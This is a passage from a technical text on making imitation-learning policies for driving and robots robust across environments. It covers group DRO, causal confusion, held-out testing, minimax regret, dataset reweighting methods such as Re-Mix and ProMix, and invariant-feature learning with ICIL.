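After full training on Waterbirds, both models fitted essentially every training photograph, yet group DRO did 17 points better in the worst group. This is possible because two objectives can have the same perfect solutions, but training on each can lead to a different one.

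Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that under certain conditions training reaches the same policy however the recordings are weighted. When a linear policy with more parameters than recordings is trained by gradient descent on squared error, each step adds a multiple of each recorded observation to the parameters, and the weights on the recordings change only those multiples. If no observation is a combination of the others, exactly one reachable set of parameters fits every recording, so training ends at those parameters under any weighting that brings the training loss to zero.

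For example, let a policy with three parameters output $\theta\cdot x$, and start it at $\theta=(0,0,0)$. There is one recording from each of two towns:

- in town A, $x=(1,0,1)$ and the expert's action is 1;
- in town B, $x=(0,1,1)$ and the expert's action is 0.

The parameters always have the form $(c_A,\,c_B,\,c_A+c_B)$. The only parameters of this form that fit both recordings have $c_A=\tfrac23$ and $c_B=-\tfrac13$, which gives $\theta=(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. A larger weight on town B reduces town B's loss sooner but leads to the same final parameters. The policy $\theta=(1,0,0)$ ignores the third feature and also fits both recordings, but training from this start does not reach it under either objective. On a new observation $(0,0,1)$, the learned policy outputs $\tfrac13$, while the policy that ignores the third feature outputs 0.

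Zhai and colleagues confirmed the linear result by training a 784-parameter model on six images of handwritten digits. Average-loss training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. For fully connected networks, they prove that the difference between the methods' outputs shrinks to zero as the network gets wider, provided that the weights on the training examples settle at positive values. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to substantially worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' findings. The Waterbirds result does not contradict the theorem, because that network had finite width and was trained for a finite time.

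Later work supports the explanation of the failure more than it supports group DRO as a remedy. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmarks on real applications in which group DRO and related methods mostly failed to beat average-loss training. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several corrections for image classifiers when data were scarce and the misleading correlation was very strong. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO. The most consistent of them adds altered copies of training images to break the correlation. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the shortcut, so their study does not directly repeat the 2019 experiments.

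They chose settings using validation data that had the same correlation as the training data and very few examples from the minority groups, and they found that this made the choice unreliable. Early stopping has the same weakness, because the stopping point also has to be chosen. With five validation examples from a group, a model that is right 60% of the time will match or beat one that is right 80% of the time in about 36% of comparisons.

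### Shortcuts that hold in every recording

More recordings usually shrink the fresh-data gap, but they don't remove a shortcut that works in all of them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe policies that rely on such shortcuts. They call this causal misidentification, though most later work calls it causal confusion. Their main example is a dashboard brake lamp, like the one described earlier. The policy drives better when the lamp is removed from the image, so giving a policy more information can make it behave worse.

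They tested this by adding the expert's previous action to what the policy observes. In three Atari games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. They also trained the same networks without it. All the policies had near-zero error on held-out recordings, but those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy that observed its previous action had a lower loss on held-out recordings but scored lower in play.

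De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in published results from a realistic driving game. A policy that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered 46% less distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

A policy that always repeats the previous action can have a low error in training. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and switches between braking and driving on once every 20 seconds. The policy is then wrong at one step in 200, or 0.5% of the time. If drivers behave this way in every training town, the policy has the same low error in all of them, so neither the min-max objective nor extrapolation with negative weights exposes the problem. If the car starts at rest, though, this policy never moves it.

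This failure can happen even in a town the policy was trained on. In the recordings, the previous action came from an expert who was watching the road. Once the policy is in control, the previous action is the policy's own and no longer carries any information about the road. Driving with the policy therefore changes the distribution of observations, and mixtures of expert recordings do not include that change.

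Researchers disagree about what to call the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes one earlier work that attributed such failures to feedback between a policy's actions and its later observations, not to causal confusion. More important for an engineer is the paper's observation that each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or burdensome questions to the expert. None of the specific fixes has been shown to work on another form, and the paper calls the whole family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

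As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues first train a single network to act on any subset of the features by hiding some of them with a random mask at each step. The learner then tries different masks in the environment and uses the total reward from each run to estimate which features to keep. On two simple control tasks, this took only tens of runs. They also tried selecting masks by asking the expert about situations where the masked policies disagreed, but this did not work in the Atari games.

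An engineer in the offline setting can use neither version. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) offers a method that needs only recordings, but the engineer must know beforehand that the previous action is the misleading feature. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither rewards nor questions to the expert, but it requires the ability to set the system's starting state.

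### Robots misled by their surroundings

A misleading feature can be as ordinary as the background colour. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) had a real robot arm take a book from a shelf. The arm had to pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour. In the test the background was always white, the colour that usually went with the horizontal pull. The cloned policy often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall, and succeeded in only 44% of runs.

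Agia and colleagues then scored each demonstration by estimating how the policy's success rate would change if that demonstration counted slightly more in training. For every action in a test run, the method estimates which demonstrations made the action more likely, then raises their scores if the run succeeded and lowers them if it failed. Re-selecting the demonstrations by this score raised success to 84%. With 25 runs per policy, the exact 95% intervals are about 24–65% before and 64–95% after, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

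Selecting demonstrations by their apparent quality hardly helped, because the horizontal pulls were more uniform and so scored well. The successful method needed 25 scored runs of the faulty policy. In a related task, the robot had to move a recycling bin whose weight had been secretly redistributed, and the original policy failed every time. Re-selecting the demonstrations raised success to between 84% and 88%, but only after the robot had failed under the new conditions, so this result isn't zero-shot transfer either.

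In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted the masking method to a simulated robot that passes a red cube from one arm to the other. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places. The standard policy completed the handover in 89% of runs with these cubes present and in 23% of runs with them removed. It still touched the red cube in 87% of the runs without the other cubes, so most failures came later in the task.

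Without the extra cubes, the policy succeeded 82% of the time with a mask selected by reward and 48% with a randomly chosen mask. This suggests that a good part of the improvement came from training with random masks rather than from finding the right one. Selecting a mask by reward also requires runs that expose the problem. When the extra cubes are present, a confused policy already succeeds 89% of the time, so success in those runs is weak evidence of which features matter.

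Chen and colleagues also varied the number, position and colour of the extra cubes in the demonstrations. When the number was equally likely to be any from one to six, the standard policy succeeded in 91% of runs with no extra cubes, slightly better than the masking method. When there were always six and only their positions and colours varied, it succeeded in 34%. The right kind of variation can show a learner that a feature is irrelevant, but someone has to record that variation or know how to simulate it.

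Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, create such variation artificially by generating videos that keep a recorded robot's movements but change the background or lighting. They tested one policy on a real robot that had to pick up a toy. Trained on real recordings alone, the policy succeeded in 55% of runs in familiar surroundings and in none when the background or the table's texture was new. Adding the generated videos raised these success rates to 70% and 85% respectively. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because each comes from only 20 runs and unfamiliar backgrounds probably don't make the task easier. The fall from 55% to zero is much harder to attribute to chance.

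Where people look also shows what matters to them. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the imitation loss when the network's activity concentrates in parts of the image that the demonstrator ignored. The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games with an eye tracker. With the previous action displayed on the screen, the penalty improved scores by an average of 27.1% over ordinary cloning, compared with 13.0% without the display. In Q*bert, the display cut the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and the penalty raised it only to 5,840. In a driving simulator, the gain was 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting.

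Driving logs rarely include eye movements, though in two games the method still worked reasonably well with only a fifth of the gaze data. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not designed to stop a policy from copying past actions when it receives a history of observations. Gaze shows where the expert looked in an image, so it helps little when the misleading information lies in the sequence of images.

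### A test with entirely new labyrinths

Many standard benchmarks for imitation learning measure little more than the fresh-data gap. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They recorded one sequence of expert actions and replayed it unchanged from 100 new starting positions. The average score was −104.9, above the −110 that counts as solving the task, so a policy can succeed on such a benchmark without responding to its observations.

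Their alternative, Labyrinth, generates small mazes and checks that no maze appears in more than one set. In the main experiment, the policies learned from images of the shortest paths through 100 five-by-five mazes. A second set of 100 mazes served for validation and a third for the final test. The start and the goal stayed in the same corners, so only the walls changed. The correct move is known for every position, and a simple search algorithm can solve any of the mazes.

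| Method | Training mazes solved | Validation mazes solved | Test mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, 1,000 passes through the data | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| DAgger, 1,000 passes | 57% | 5% | 4% |
| GAIL, 1,000 passes | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| Behaviour cloning, 10,000 passes | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| Behaviour cloning with a larger network (ResNet-18) | 100% | 56% | 53% |

DAgger and GAIL could interact only with the training mazes, and this did little to improve their performance in new ones. Interaction helps a policy handle the situations its own actions lead to, but those situations still occur within the layouts of the training mazes.

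Training performance is a limited guide to test performance. The policies in the last two rows both solved every training maze, yet one solved 34% of the test mazes and the other 53%. Ten times as much training raised test success from 2% to 34%, so early stopping is not a general cure. The shorter run had not yet learned the training mazes, whereas the classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues had long since fitted their data. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that even the best policy had learned better visual features but not how to navigate.

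### Holding out whole environments

An engineer choosing between policies therefore needs to test them in environments not used in training. Engineers often test on a random tenth of all recorded moments instead, but this measures only the fresh-data gap, and measures it badly. In a recording with ten images a second, about 99% of the held-out images would be a tenth of a second from a training image, so a policy that memorised its training images could do well. Holding out whole drives removes this overlap, but those drives still share the streets, cameras and driving habits of the training towns.

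Engineers should use the held-out towns to make every choice that affects the policy, including network size, the strength of any penalty and when to stop training. In the labyrinth experiment, success rates on the validation mazes correctly ranked the larger network above the smaller one, which training success rates could not do. Validation was less reliable for another method, which solved 21% of the validation mazes but only 5% of the test mazes. An unbiased estimate of the final policy's loss requires further towns that influenced none of these choices.

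With only five towns, setting several aside leaves few for training. The engineer can instead train five policies with the same settings, leaving out a different town each time, and record each policy's loss in the town left out of its training. The engineer repeats this for each group of settings and picks the group with the lowest worst held-out loss. Those settings can then be used to train a final policy on all five towns, though no town is left to test it.

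As with the reversed brake lamps, a held-out town exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. It is therefore better to hold out towns that differ from the rest in ways likely to matter, such as which side of the road cars drive on or the type of camera, than the most typical ones.

The test should also let the policy act when it is safe to do so, at least in a simulator. On recordings from a held-out town, the policy that repeats its previous action would again be wrong at only one step in 200, but a single closed-loop run from a standstill would show that the car never sets off.

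## Noisy demonstrations and loss measured against a reference policy

A high imitation loss in one town may mean that the policy copies the driver badly, or only that the driver is hard to predict. With logarithmic loss, the two parts add up exactly. Let $p_e(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the expert in environment $e$ takes action $a$ after observation $x$. Then

$$R_e(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_e\big[-\ln p_e(a\mid x)\big]}_{\text{unpredictability of the expert}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\ln\frac{p_e(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}\Big]}_{\text{departure from the expert}}.$$

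The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never negative and is zero only for a policy that copies the expert perfectly. Squared loss splits the same way, into the variance of the expert's action and the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's average action.

Robot recordings can differ widely in the first term. An inexperienced operator may hesitate and overshoot, and some tasks allow many good movements. Hejna and colleagues suggest that unscrewing a bottle cap might always have a higher loss than picking up and putting down an object. The min-max objective compares only the totals, so it can concentrate on an environment where the first term is large and further training doesn't help.

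### How the noisiest environment takes over

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of this, restated here as imitation. The expert in town A always steers at 0.1. The expert in town B steers at 0 or at 1 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. The learner can choose between two policies, one that always outputs 0.3 and one that always outputs 0.6, and the loss is squared error. A policy's regret in a town is its loss minus the lowest loss any available policy has there.

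| Policy's output | Loss in A | Loss in B | Worst loss | Regret in A | Regret in B | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss selects the output 0.6, which lowers the loss in town B by 0.03 but raises it in town A by 0.21. Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3, because regret subtracts out the expert's own variance, which accounts for nearly all of the loss in town B.

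Allowing more policies does not fix the problem. If the learner can output any number, the min-max loss solution is 0.5, the same as it would be without town A. That output has the lowest possible loss in town B, 0.25, and a loss of only 0.16 in town A. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition for linear rules with squared loss. If the best rule for one environment has its highest loss in that environment, it is the min-max solution, even if other rules would do much better in the other environments.

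In the same example, the min-max regret solution is 0.3, which is halfway between the two experts' averages and has a regret of 0.04 in each town. Mo and colleagues prove that a single environment can never determine the min-max regret solution unless all environments have the same best linear rule.

### What a low worst-case regret guarantees

Regret is one form of excess loss, which is the policy's loss minus the loss of a reference policy on the same data:

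$$X_e(\pi)=R_e(\pi)-b_e.$$

For regret, the baseline $b_e$ is the loss of the best available policy for environment $e$, so each environment has its own reference policy.

The guarantee for mixtures also holds for regret. No policy can have a loss below $b_e$ in environment $e$, so none can have a loss below $\sum_e q_eb_e$ on a mixture with weights $q$. The regret on the mixture is therefore at most $\sum_e q_eX_e(\pi)$, which is at most the worst regret. A policy with a worst regret of 0.04 has a loss within 0.04 of the best available policy's on every mixture of the training environments. Its loss may still be high, as in town B, where the output 0.3 has a loss of 0.29.

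Agarwal and Zhang compare the two guarantees for environments where the quantity to predict has the same average but a different variance. Minimising the worst regret limits the loss in each environment to that environment's own variance plus an estimation error. Minimising the worst loss guarantees only that the loss in each environment is at most the largest variance in any environment, plus a similar error. With $n$ recordings, the estimation error is generally of order $1/\sqrt n$. For squared loss and a convex set of policies, Agarwal and Zhang improve this to $1/n$ for regret, and they construct a case in which minimising the worst loss cannot do better than about $1/\sqrt n$. Regret does better because much of the chance variation in the recordings affects the policy and its baseline equally and cancels.

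In environments that are not mixtures of the training environments, controlling excess loss gives no better guarantee than controlling raw loss. The difference between two losses that lie between 0 and $B$ can be anything from $-B$ to $B$, so for a fixed reference policy the distance term in the earlier bound doubles to $2B\,\mathrm{TV}(P',P_q)$. Subtracting a baseline also doesn't prevent a policy from relying on shortcuts. The brake-lamp policy had the lowest error in both training towns, so its regret there is zero, but its regret in the town with reversed lamps is 0.75.

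Mo and colleagues extend the guarantee beyond the mixtures by assuming that the training environments are independent draws from a population. They bound the gap between the learned policy's worst regret over that population and the lowest worst regret any policy could achieve. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of recordings per environment grows. Another shrinks roughly as $K^{-1/\alpha}$, where $K$ is the number of environments and a larger $\alpha$ means that environments close to the worst one are rarer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving this part takes twice as many environments if $\alpha=1$ and sixteen times as many if $\alpha=4$. The result applies only when $K$ is large enough, so it is of little use to an engineer with recordings from only five towns.

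Minimising the worst regret can also select a worse policy than minimising the worst loss. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, with a small constant filled in, three policies have losses of 0, 0.50 and 0.51 in one environment and 1.00, 0.90 and 0.40 in another. Their worst regrets are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.51, so minimising the worst regret selects the second policy. Minimising the worst loss selects the third, whose loss is 0.01 higher than the second's in the first environment but 0.50 lower in the other. The regret objective makes the worse choice because the first policy, which is perfect in one environment and useless in the other, sets a baseline that no sensible compromise can approach. Agarwal and Zhang note that overfitting could produce such a policy.

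### One reference policy for every environment

Computing regret exactly requires first training a separate policy for each environment. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the lowest achievable losses from samples during optimisation. These estimates bias the updates, but the paper proves that the bias remains under control for convex losses. A more basic difficulty is that a large network can completely memorise a small robot dataset. The baseline is then zero, so the excess loss equals the raw loss.

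An option that takes less compute is to train one reference policy on all the recordings and use its loss in each environment as the baseline. This changes the objective substantially. Suppose that 90% of the recordings in the steering example come from town A. Average-loss training then gives the output 0.14. Relative to this policy, any higher output has positive excess loss in town A, and any lower output has positive excess loss in town B. The output 0.14 therefore has the lowest worst-case excess loss, even though its regret in town B is 0.13.

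The same holds for any reference policy that exactly minimises an average loss in which every environment has some weight. No policy can beat it in every environment, because that policy would also have a lower average loss. The lowest achievable worst-case excess loss is therefore zero, and the reference policy attains it. Mo and colleagues make a related criticism of methods with a common baseline, whose solutions tend towards that baseline and are only as good as it is. In practice, training stops well short of an exact minimum. The weights then reflect how far the learner lags behind the reference policy in each environment during training, which can still be useful.

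### Choosing weights for robot datasets

Hejna and colleagues brought this approach to robot imitation with *Re-Mix*. They adapted it from *DoReMi* (2023), a method for choosing the proportions of different kinds of text in a language model's training data. *Re-Mix* has five steps, and the first two deal with mismatched units and outlying actions, as described earlier:

1. Rescale the actions in each dataset separately to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
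2. Sort each component of the action into bins.
3. Train a reference policy on all the data, with each dataset weighted by its size. Keep the latest saved version that has not overfitted any dataset, judging by the gap between its training loss and its loss on held-out recordings.
4. Train a second policy against the excess loss, with the same game between weights and policy as in group DRO, and average the weights over the whole run.
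5. Discard that policy and train a final one in the ordinary way, with the averaged weights held fixed.

The final policy can be of a different type. In the experiments it was a diffusion policy, which produces actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps.

The main test covered 11 datasets with about 350,000 demonstrations, the collection used to train RT-X, an earlier family of general robot policies. On average, the learned weights outperformed weighting by size by 38% and weights chosen by human experts by 32%. The comparison covered four tasks with ten attempts each, on two kinds of robot arm. When the researchers used the weights to select a quarter of the data, the final policies succeeded in 82.5% of attempts with the learned weights, 52.5% with the experts' weights and 37.5% with weighting by size.

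The fall in the Kuka dataset's share from 24.9% to 12.1% is easy to explain, because a robot collected the data automatically and many of its movements were poor. The rise in the Toto dataset's share from 3.4% to 16.3% is more troubling. Hejna and colleagues suspect that it rose because Toto's actions have an unusual distribution even after rescaling. Toto happened to include pouring movements similar to one of the test tasks. But they acknowledge that giving more weight to datasets with unusual actions isn't necessarily desirable, so a large excess loss doesn't always mean that the data is useful.

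On a second collection, Bridge V2, the learned weights made no notable difference when the policy trained on all the data. Hejna and colleagues suggest this is because the policy could fit all 32 scenes well, whatever their weights. The weights did help when they were used to choose which quarter of the data to keep. Reweighting may therefore matter mainly when a policy cannot train on all the data or cannot fit it all well.

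The researchers did not have the robots that produced the recordings, so they built their own setups, where policies trained only on the existing datasets failed. They then added 25 local demonstrations for each of a few tasks, which made up 5% of the training mixture. The test tasks involved new objects, positions or containers on one robot arm, but were the same as the demonstrated tasks on the other. The results are evidence that better weights make a policy easier to adapt to a new setup, not evidence of zero-shot transfer.

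### Good and bad operators

Hejna and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly in simulation, using 300 demonstrations of placing a nut on a peg. They divided the demonstrations by operator, with two operators labelled "better", two "okay" and two "worse". The worse operators took longer, so weighting by the amount of data gave them 43.7% of the weight and the better ones 23.2%. The learned weights gave the worse operators 30.7% and the better ones 42.8%. With half the data, the robot succeeded in 77 of 100 attempts using the learned weights and in 53 using weighting by size. The method had no access to the labels, so this is good evidence that excess loss can identify demonstrations that should get less weight.

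How much less the worse operators' demonstrations are worth depends on how success is defined. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the same task and the same better and worse operators, but its policies received object positions instead of images. With a 25-second limit, reaching the same success rate took 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the worse operators as from the better ones. With a 100-second limit, it took only 1.11 times as many, because most of the difference was in speed. The imitation loss contains no time limit, so weights based on it cannot account for this effect.

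Guo and colleagues also found that mixing the two groups' demonstrations can make them less useful. With 25 seconds, a set drawn half from each group needed 13% more demonstrations than the groups' separate values would predict. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the mixed set did slightly worse than a set from the worse operators alone (47% against 52%). A single number for each dataset cannot capture such interactions.

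### Small models and evenly spread weights

*Re-Mix* has to train two policies on the full data before training the final one. In *ProMix*, Sima and colleagues search for the weights with two small models of 15 million trainable parameters each, which takes 11 hours on a single graphics processor. They estimate that a full-scale search would take 16 hours for their 50-million-parameter policy and 192 hours for one with 7 billion parameters. Their reference policy gives every group of data equal weight, whatever its size.

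An example with two datasets shows why loss is measured against a reference policy. In dataset A, the demonstrations are so noisy that no policy can get the loss below 0.90, and both the learner and the reference policy already have that loss. In dataset B, the learner has a loss of 0.60 and the reference policy 0.50, while 0.20 is attainable. Minimising the worst-case raw loss puts all the weight on A, where no improvement is possible. The excess loss, which is the learner's loss minus the reference policy's, is 0 on A and 0.10 on B, so using it puts all the weight on B.

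To keep the weights spread out, the method adds the entropy term $-\lambda\sum_e q_e\ln q_e$, which is largest when the weights are equal. For fixed excess losses, the best weights are proportional to $\exp(X_e/\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value Sima and colleagues chose, dataset B gets 73% of the weight and A gets 27%. If the method used raw losses instead of excess losses, A would still get 95% even with the entropy term.

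The weights were tested on about 9,500 recorded episodes in seven groups, each with one robot and one kind of task. Every row of the table describes a final policy with 50 million parameters.

| Weights | Average success | Success in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Equal | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Chosen by experts | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| *Re-Mix*, reimplemented | 74.8% | 65.4% |
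| *ProMix* | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| *ProMix* without the reference policy | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| *ProMix* without the entropy term | 73.8% | 48.7% |

The improvement over equal weights is much larger than the variation between training runs, but the lead over *Re-Mix* is not, and Sima and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent apart from cost. The weights also helped at the other two model sizes, including a 7-billion-parameter policy with a different architecture.

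Sima and colleagues list separate results for five of the seven groups, and all five improved. The averages imply that mean success in the other two, wiping tables and handling mugs, fell from 80.5% to 74.9%. These two groups supply about 65% of the episodes. The worst group was peg insertion with equal weights and one of these two with the learned weights. Such trade-offs are to be expected from a method that targets the worst case, but an engineer who mainly needs a robot to wipe tables might prefer equal weights.

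The last two rows each remove one component. Without the reference policy, the method minimises the worst raw loss, and success in the worst group falls by 14.3 percentage points, even with 50% more training steps for the weight search. This supports the argument about noise, but raw losses also made the weights more concentrated. Their entropy equalled that of an even split among 2.3 groups, compared with 3.5 for the full method. Some of the fall may therefore come from neglecting too many groups rather than from favouring noisy ones.

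Removing the entropy term hurt the worst group even more, lowering its performance by 19.8 points to below its level with equal weights. The weights collapsed almost entirely onto one group. Excess loss alone therefore did not protect the worst group in this experiment, and a large part of the benefit came from the entropy term, which pushes the weights to stay spread out.

All these tests used held-out tasks, but on the same kinds of robot that supplied the training data. They measure how well a policy shares its capacity among those robots, and give no direct evidence about its performance on a new kind of robot.

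### The final policy minimises an average

Both robot methods use the min-max game only to find weights. The final policy minimises an ordinary weighted average rather than solving the game, so neither guarantee from the theory automatically applies to it. Hejna and colleagues chose this design because policies trained directly on the worst case often do worse overall. Suitable weights exist if the losses are convex, but weights averaged over the training of a different model, with binned actions or far fewer parameters, may not be suitable.

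*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) proves that any local minimum of a weighted average of losses is also a local solution of a min-max problem with suitable baselines. Those baselines are the final policy's own losses, so every excess loss is zero by construction, and the theorem does not show that the policy is good in any environment. To bound the worst excess loss, an engineer has to measure the final policy's loss in each environment and compare it with a baseline chosen beforehand.

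Weighting also treats a noisy recording as equally unreliable in every respect. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ambient Diffusion Policy* that even with the best weights, a policy trained to reproduce a mixture will reproduce some of its poor behaviour. Clumsy operators may have the right plan but execute it badly. A diffusion policy settles the overall plan while its actions are still very noisy and the fine movements near the end of denoising, so Wei and colleagues use poor recordings only at the noise levels where they resemble good ones. On two real tasks with a large mixed collection, this outperformed ordinary weighting by up to 33%. The engineer must identify which recordings are good. In these experiments, those were expert demonstrations on the target robot in the target environment, which an engineer preparing for an unknown kitchen doesn't have.

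### When the reference policy is poor

The weights can be no better than the reference policy. In the example with datasets A and B, suppose the reference policy has memorised the noisy recordings in A, so its loss there is zero. The excess loss in A is then 0.90, and the weight returns to A, where the learner cannot improve on new recordings. Hejna and colleagues measured the effect of a milder error of this kind. When they used a reference policy saved 50,000 steps after it began to overfit, average success fell by more than 15%.

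A reference policy that has learned too little causes the opposite error. If its loss in dataset B were 0.70, the learner's excess loss there would be −0.10, compared with 0 in A. Most of the weight would then go to A, even though the learner could still reduce its loss in B from 0.60 to 0.20. The risk is greater in small or unusual environments, because a reference policy trained mostly on other data may do badly there and make the learner's poor result look acceptable.

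Sima and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reference policy that is competent in every group, and that the entropy term reduces the damage from a bad one but doesn't prevent it. *DoReMi* partly remedies a bad initial choice of weights by repeating the procedure, training each new reference policy with the weights from the previous round. One way to check the reference policy is to train a separate policy on each environment that has enough recordings. If the separate policy does much better on held-out recordings from its environment, the reference policy's loss is too lenient a baseline there.

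## Policies that use only features shared across environments

In the brake-lamp example, no weighting of the training towns favours the road policy, because the lamp policy is more accurate in both. Another approach is to restrict which features the policy may use. If the expert's action depends only on features that play the same role everywhere, a policy limited to those features can maintain the same loss in towns far outside any mixture of the training towns.

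Let $s$ stand for these shared features, and suppose that the expert follows the same probabilities $p(a\mid s)$ in every environment. For a policy that acts on $s$ alone, let $r(s)$ be the average loss when the features have the value $s$. Then

$$r(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(a\mid s)}\big[\ell(\pi;s,a)\big],\qquad R_e(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_e(s)}\big[r(s)\big].$$

The function $r$ is the same everywhere, so the loss can change only if some values of $s$ become more or less common. If every value is equally common in all environments, the policy has exactly the same loss in each, however much the rest of the observation differs. Otherwise, the earlier bound still holds, but with a distance that depends only on $s$:

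$$R'(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R_e(\pi)\;+\;B\,\min_q\mathrm{TV}\big(p'(s),p_q(s)\big).$$

The original bound on the road policy's error in the town with reversed lamps was 95%. Road views have the same distribution there as in the training towns, so the distance between the two distributions is now zero and the bound falls to 15%, which is the policy's true error. Finding the shared features is the hard part, because nothing in the recordings marks them.

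### What ICIL assumes

Bica and colleagues designed Invariant Causal Imitation Learning (ICIL) to find the shared features from recordings alone. The method rests on three main assumptions:

- Every observation combines a shared state $s$, which is latent (not measured directly), with other features $\eta$. Both can be recovered from the observation, and the expert acts on $s$ alone. The state has the same distribution, the same dynamics and the same relation to the expert's action in every environment.
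- The training environments differ from one another, but only in the other features.
- The recordings contain everything that influenced the expert's actions.

A more technical assumption is that the next observation depends only on the current observation and action.

These conditions are strict. ICIL allows only the dynamics of the irrelevant features to differ between environments. Clouds may move faster in one town than in another, but a loaded van that takes longer to stop violates the assumption. Switching from driving on the right to driving on the left also violates the conditions, because the same state then requires a different action. Even a difference in how often cars double-park breaks the requirement that the state has the same distribution in every environment.

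Hidden causes are also common in practice. A clinician may order both a blood test and a ventilator because a patient looks unwell, but no one records how the patient looked. The blood test then predicts ventilation in the records without causing it, and may no longer predict it in a hospital that tests everyone. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) studies imitation when the expert has information that the recordings lack. One remedy it considers is a policy that recovers some of the missing information from the history of the run. However, as earlier examples showed, a policy with access to history can also learn to repeat its past actions.

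### How ICIL trains a policy

ICIL uses one encoder, a neural network that turns any observation into an estimate of $s$, for all environments. Each training environment also has its own encoder for $\eta$. Training combines five losses:

1. An environment classifier tries to tell from the estimate of $s$ which environment an observation came from, while the shared encoder learns to make this impossible. The measure of success is the entropy of the classifier's answer. With two environments, the entropy is 0.69 if the classifier gives each a probability of one half, and 0.33 if it is 90% sure of one.
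2. A dynamics model predicts how $s$ and $\eta$ will change after an action, and a decoder turns the result into a predicted next observation. The loss is the squared error of this prediction. It stops the encoder from fooling the classifier by throwing everything away.
3. A penalty on mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent, keeps $s$ and $\eta$ from containing the same information. A further network estimates the mutual information during training.
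4. The cloning loss is the usual negative log-probability of the expert's action, given the estimate of $s$.
5. An energy model, trained beforehand, assigns low values to observations like those in the recordings and high values to others. The policy proposes an action, the dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the loss is that observation's energy. This discourages the policy from leaving familiar situations, although it looks only one step ahead.

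In a new environment, the policy needs only the shared encoder, so it requires no label or data from there in advance.

ICIL aims for a low worst-case loss, but none of its five losses contains a maximum. Each is a sum over the training environments, and in practice the algorithm averages over batches drawn from the pooled recordings. Only the assumptions connect these losses to the worst case. If they hold and the encoder finds $s$ exactly, the policy has the same loss in every environment, so its average and maximum losses are equal. If the encoder retains a shortcut, the objective does not limit the loss in the worst environment.

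### Tests on control tasks and hospital records

Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. They added copies of three of the true state variables to the observation, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. In the test environments the multiplier was a random number between −1 and 1, so a copy could have the opposite sign from the original variable. The learners received between 1 and 20 demonstrations from each training environment, and ICIL consistently scored higher in the new environments than the other offline methods. On the pole task, behaviour cloning did well in a training environment but failed in the new ones, and removing the classifier term from ICIL hurt its performance more than removing any other term.

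The fourth task was the game Beam Rider with a tilted picture. The test angle was halfway between the two training angles, so success there is little evidence that a policy would handle more extreme angles.

The medical test used intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database to predict each hour whether clinicians would put a patient on a mechanical ventilator. It had two training environments and one test environment, with 2,000 patients in each. The researchers added 20 artificial features to the real measurements. Each artificial feature matched the clinicians' action with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. ICIL predicted 85.5% of the test actions correctly, against 78.3% for behaviour cloning and 79.4% for the best of the other methods. The standard deviation over ten runs was at most 0.4 percentage points, so chance does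 not explain the lead.

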